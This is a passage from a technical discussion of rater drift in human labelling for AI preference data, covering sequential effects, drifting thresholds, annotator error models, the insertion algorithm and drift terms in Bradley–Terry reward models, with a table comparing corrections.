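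Mignemi and colleagues then applied the model to 100 people who had each rated ten smells at home. The original experimenters had recorded the order, varied it between participants and included the same two smells in every set, which provided the necessary overlap. People told the smells apart better as they went on, at least until the eighth or ninth smell. Estimates of ρ were very uncertain, and the intervals included zero even for the largest estimates.

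Adding the sequence terms improved the model's predictive score by 14 points, after terms for how particular raters and questions interacted with particular smells had improved it by about 1,500. A project that has modelled neither should probably start with the interactions, though people may disagree more about smells than about chatbot answers.

### Random drift that looks like a sequential effect

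Analysts can easily mistake a drifting threshold for a reaction to the previous answer. Suppose a rater approves 65% of answers during a long lenient stretch and 35% during an equally long strict one. Within each stretch, no decision affects the next. But most approvals come from the lenient stretch, so the rater approves 54.5% of the answers that follow an approval and 45.5% of those that follow a rejection. An analyst who assumes a fixed threshold would conclude that the rater tends to repeat decisions.

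One proposed remedy relies on the fact that a later decision cannot influence an earlier one. If a decision seems to depend on the one after it, the link must come from something they share, such as the threshold. Researchers can therefore subtract this apparent backward influence from the apparent influence of earlier decisions on later ones. Vloeberghs and colleagues cite work by Gupta and Brody, which found that the subtraction gives wrong answers when people respond to successes and failures in certain ways.

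Their own model estimates both influences at once:

P(yes) = σ(w₁ · evidence + w₂ · previous answer + xₜ)

The term xₜ is the drifting threshold. It follows the autoregressive process from the discussion of drift and noise, in which the parameter a sets how long a shift in the threshold lasts. The model is hierarchical, so it estimates everyone's parameters together and pulls uncertain individual estimates towards the group's.

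Vloeberghs and colleagues simulated people whose previous answer had a true influence of w₂ = 0.5 on their next one. A model with a fixed threshold overestimated w₂, and the estimate rose as drift became stronger. A model that included drift gave estimates consistent with 0.5 in every condition, including the one without drift.

The model can also reconstruct the path of each person's threshold. In a typical simulation with 50 people and 500 decisions each, the correlation between estimated and true paths averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.96 across individuals. Adding people improved group-level estimates more than adding decisions per person did.

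In real data from 20 people who each made 2,790 perceptual decisions, estimates of a ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. At those values, half of a threshold movement fades within three to 17 decisions, so the fluctuations in this experiment were short-lived, unlike the slow changes that would affect a whole afternoon of labels. One earlier method fixed a at 1, so that movements never fade. Gupta and Brody had fixed it at 0.9995, which implies that half of a movement remains after almost 1,400 decisions. Using that value made the reconstructed paths less accurate.

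The model would be difficult to apply to preference data because it treats the strength of the evidence as known. An experimenter can measure the contrast of an image, but researchers collect ratings because they do not know how good the answers are. At three minutes per answer, one rater would also need 25 hours to make 500 decisions, and the model's assumption that sensitivity stays constant may not hold over that time.

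### Changing users and changing accuracy

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because people's film ratings depend partly on how generous they feel. In 2009 Yehuda Koren published a model for Netflix ratings in which both users and films have biases that change over time. A user's bias has a fixed part, a gradual trend and a separate term for each day. Many people rate the same film on different dates, so the data contain plenty of overlap.

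The daily term can capture a sudden change of mood, but it gives no estimate for days without ratings. This doesn't matter when correcting labels a project already has. But if a rater spends a whole day on one new model's answers, and nobody judges those answers on another day, the daily term fails for the same reason session centring does.

Other models estimate how often each annotator is right. In 2010 Pinar Donmez, Jaime Carbonell and Jeff Schneider modeled this accuracy as changing in small random steps and updated the estimate as new labels arrived. But accuracy alone is a poor guide to thresholds because it may barely change when a rater becomes stricter.

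For approve/reject labels, a confusion matrix records the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, explain how the Dawid–Skene model from the late 1970s jointly estimates the true labels and each annotator's confusion matrix. The standard version assumes that an annotator's error rates never change, but a project could estimate separate rates for each session.

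These rates determine how much weight to give a label. For the rater in the first worked example, whose c rose from 0 to 0.5, a morning approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by 3.4, and a morning rejection divides them by 3.4. In the afternoon, when the rater is stricter, an approval multiplies the odds by 5.7, while a rejection divides them by only 2.2. The correction therefore treats the afternoon's rejections as weaker evidence, but it does not identify which of the rejected answers the rater would have approved in the morning.

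The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that, given the true label, annotators make mistakes independently of one another. Shared drift breaks this assumption. If all the annotators become stricter after lunch, the model treats three rejections of the same good answer as three independent pieces of evidence that it is bad. Ibrahim and colleagues also note that an objectively true label does not always exist, and there is often none for helpfulness or tone.

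### Scores that depend on the items already seen

Wang and Pananjady model short competitions, in which judges learn the range of quality as they go. The score depends on two numbers: the item's position t, and its rank r among the items seen so far, where 1 is the worst. In the simplest version,

score = r/(t + 1) + noise

The first item always gets a score of about 1/2, because the judge has nothing to compare it with. Wang and Pananjady prove that scoring each item by its rank among those seen so far minimises the expected squared error in predicting final ranks, if every order is equally likely. Sensible judges can therefore produce scores that put items in the wrong order.

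The insertion algorithm reverses the rule by multiplying each score by t + 1, rounding the result to the nearest possible rank, and inserting the item at that rank among the earlier ones. The table shows an example with five items, from the worst (1) to the best (5), and no noise.

| Position | True rank | Rank among items so far | Score | Positions in order, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
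| 1st | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1st |
| 2nd | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 1st, 2nd |
| 3rd | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd |
| 4th | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th |
| 5th | 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1st, 5th, 2nd, 3rd, 4th |

Ranking by scores alone would put the fifth item last, behind the first, although the fifth is better. The algorithm places it correctly because a score of 0.33 in fifth position means second from the bottom.

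Without noise, the algorithm always recovers the true order, whereas ranking by raw scores misplaces items by a constant fraction of the list's length for some orders. If the noise never exceeds δ and the order is random, the algorithm places items, on average, within a constant multiple of δ of their true positions, measured as a fraction of the list's length. No other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The bound for any single position is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

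The guarantees assume that people score as the model describes, and experiments with online workers gave mixed support for this assumption. Workers saw circles one at a time and estimated how large each was compared with the whole set. In one experiment, 240 workers each saw five circles, and every possible order was used across the group. The ranking from their raw scores was already good, and the algorithm overcorrected it.

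The algorithm did better on orders chosen to cause scoring errors. Fifty workers saw circles in the order from the table, and 25 of them correctly recalled that the last circle was larger than the first. Yet 16 of these 25 had given scores that did not put the two circles in the right order. The algorithm ranked the circles more accurately than the raw scores did.

Overcorrection can occur because people bring expectations to the task. Wang and Pananjady represent these expectations as n₀ imaginary items that the judge saw earlier, which changes the denominator from t + 1 to n₀ + t + 1. In a third experiment, with ten circles, the algorithm made large errors when n₀ was zero but did better than the raw scores when n₀ was 5 or 10. A project would have to estimate n₀, for instance from a trial with a known order.

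The algorithm changes the scores less when n₀ is larger. An annotator who has already read 500 answers would need almost no correction of this kind, so the method suits the first few judgements of a new rater or a new task. It would not detect a threshold that rises slowly over hundreds of answers. Wang and Pananjady recommend using it to aid discussion, not to replace the original scores.

### Adding drift to the Bradley–Terry model

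Developers can also add terms for drift to the Bradley–Terry likelihood, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in its standard form. Let Δ be r_A − r_B, let αⱼ(t) be rater j's tie threshold at time t, and let γⱼ(t) be the rater's preference for the left side. If s is 1 when A is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, then

P(A preferred) = σ(Δ + s·γⱼ(t) − αⱼ(t))

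P(B preferred) = σ(−Δ − s·γⱼ(t) − αⱼ(t))

and the remaining probability is that of a tie. Training minimises the sum of −log P over the recorded verdicts, plus a penalty on changes in α and γ from one session to the next. The penalty has the same purpose as the Markov chain in Uto's model. After training, developers keep the rewards and discard α and γ.

Suppose there are no ties, and A wins 73% of the time when shown on the left and 50% when shown on the right. A's log odds of winning are then 1 and 0. Their average, 0.5, is the reward gap Δ, and half their difference, also 0.5, is the preference for the left.

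If there is no side preference but raters declare ties, then

Δ = ½[logit P(A preferred) − logit P(B preferred)]

α = −½[logit P(A preferred) + logit P(B preferred)]

where logit p is the log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)]. In the earlier example of a rater who became more reluctant to choose, A's share fell from 57% to 43% and B's from 33% to 21%. These formulas give a gap of 0.5 both times and attribute the change to α, which rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

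The tie threshold, α, is easier to recover than an approval threshold because raising it lowers both responses' shares of the verdicts, while a wider gap between the responses raises one share and lowers the other. But estimating α this way requires many verdicts on the same pair. If each pair gets only one, an increase in ties could also mean that the responses have become more alike, so the project again needs pairs that raters judge in more than one session.

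A reward model for approve/reject labels could include the threshold directly:

P(approve) = σ(r(text) − τⱼ(t))

Since the reward depends on the text, similar answers from different sessions would provide partial overlap. This approach would fail when a new model with a recognisable style arrives just as the threshold shifts, because the reward model could attribute the change in approvals to the style.

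Existing reward models rarely include such terms. Most methods in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) take only the pairwise choice as input, without the rater or the time. Some newer methods allow for differences between annotators. BA-DPO, discussed earlier, gives each annotator a separate, fixed bias. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes another approach, which models annotators as a mixture of types with different preferences.

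*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites a proof that learning how preferences are distributed among such annotators requires rankings of at least three responses, rather than pairwise choices alone. None of these results shows whether a term that changes over time would improve a reward model trained on judgments from raters who really drifted.

### Choosing a correction

| Method | Data needed | What it corrects | How it fails |
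|---|---|---|---|
| Session centring | Scores by rater and session, in random order | A shift between sessions | Removes real differences in quality |
| Rasch model with a Markov chain | Several raters per item, with overlap between periods | Gradual changes in each rater's severity | Smooths away real jumps, or finds false ones, if the assumed drift is wrong |
| Rasch model with a preceding-item term | The exact order, and items shared between raters | Contrast, assimilation and changing discrimination | Adds error when the order has no effect |
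| Hierarchical criterion model | Hundreds of decisions per person and known evidence | Short-lived threshold movements | Requires the quality it is supposed to estimate |
| Time-varying user bias | Items rated by many people on different dates | Trends and daily shifts | Confuses a rater's shift with a new batch judged on one day |
| Error rates per session | Several raters per item, or reference items | The weight of each approval and rejection | Treats shared errors as independent evidence |
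| Insertion algorithm | One short sequence in a known order | Cautious early scores | Overcorrects experienced raters |
| Extended Bradley–Terry model | Rater, session and side, with ties kept | Tie thresholds and side preferences | Confuses closer pairs with a higher tie threshold |

Before relying on any of these corrections, a team can test it by setting aside some reference items, fitting the correction without them, and checking whether the corrected estimates match the items' recorded quality better than the original labels do. If they don't, the simulations by Mignemi and colleagues suggest that the correction may be adding error.

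### When the rater was right to change

All of these methods can remove improvements in a rater's judgment along with the drift. In the earlier case, a rater discovers an invented citation and starts checking references. Suppose this happens at lunch, after the rater has approved 60 of the morning's 100 answers. The afternoon's answers are equally good on average, but the rater now rejects ten with invented citations that they would have approved before, so approvals fall to 50.

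A threshold model would treat this as a threshold rise of about 0.25 and add that amount to the estimated quality of every afternoon answer. The 90 answers without a citation problem would get an increase they don't need, and the ten with invented citations would regain part of what they had just lost. The morning's mistaken approvals would stay in the data.

If a rater has started checking citations, estimating separate shifts for answers with and without them would show a change only in the first group, whereas a general increase in strictness should affect both. Asking the rater for reasons is even more direct, as it is for other criteria that people revise while grading. Reference items can mislead here, because if an expert approved an item before anyone checked its citations, the rater's correct rejection would be counted as an error.

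Even if the model correctly estimates that the threshold was 0.25 higher in the afternoon, the project still has to decide which session's standard to apply to both. If the afternoon's standard is the better one, lowering all the morning's estimates by 0.25 would not identify the answers with invented citations, so someone would have to reread the morning's answers to find them.
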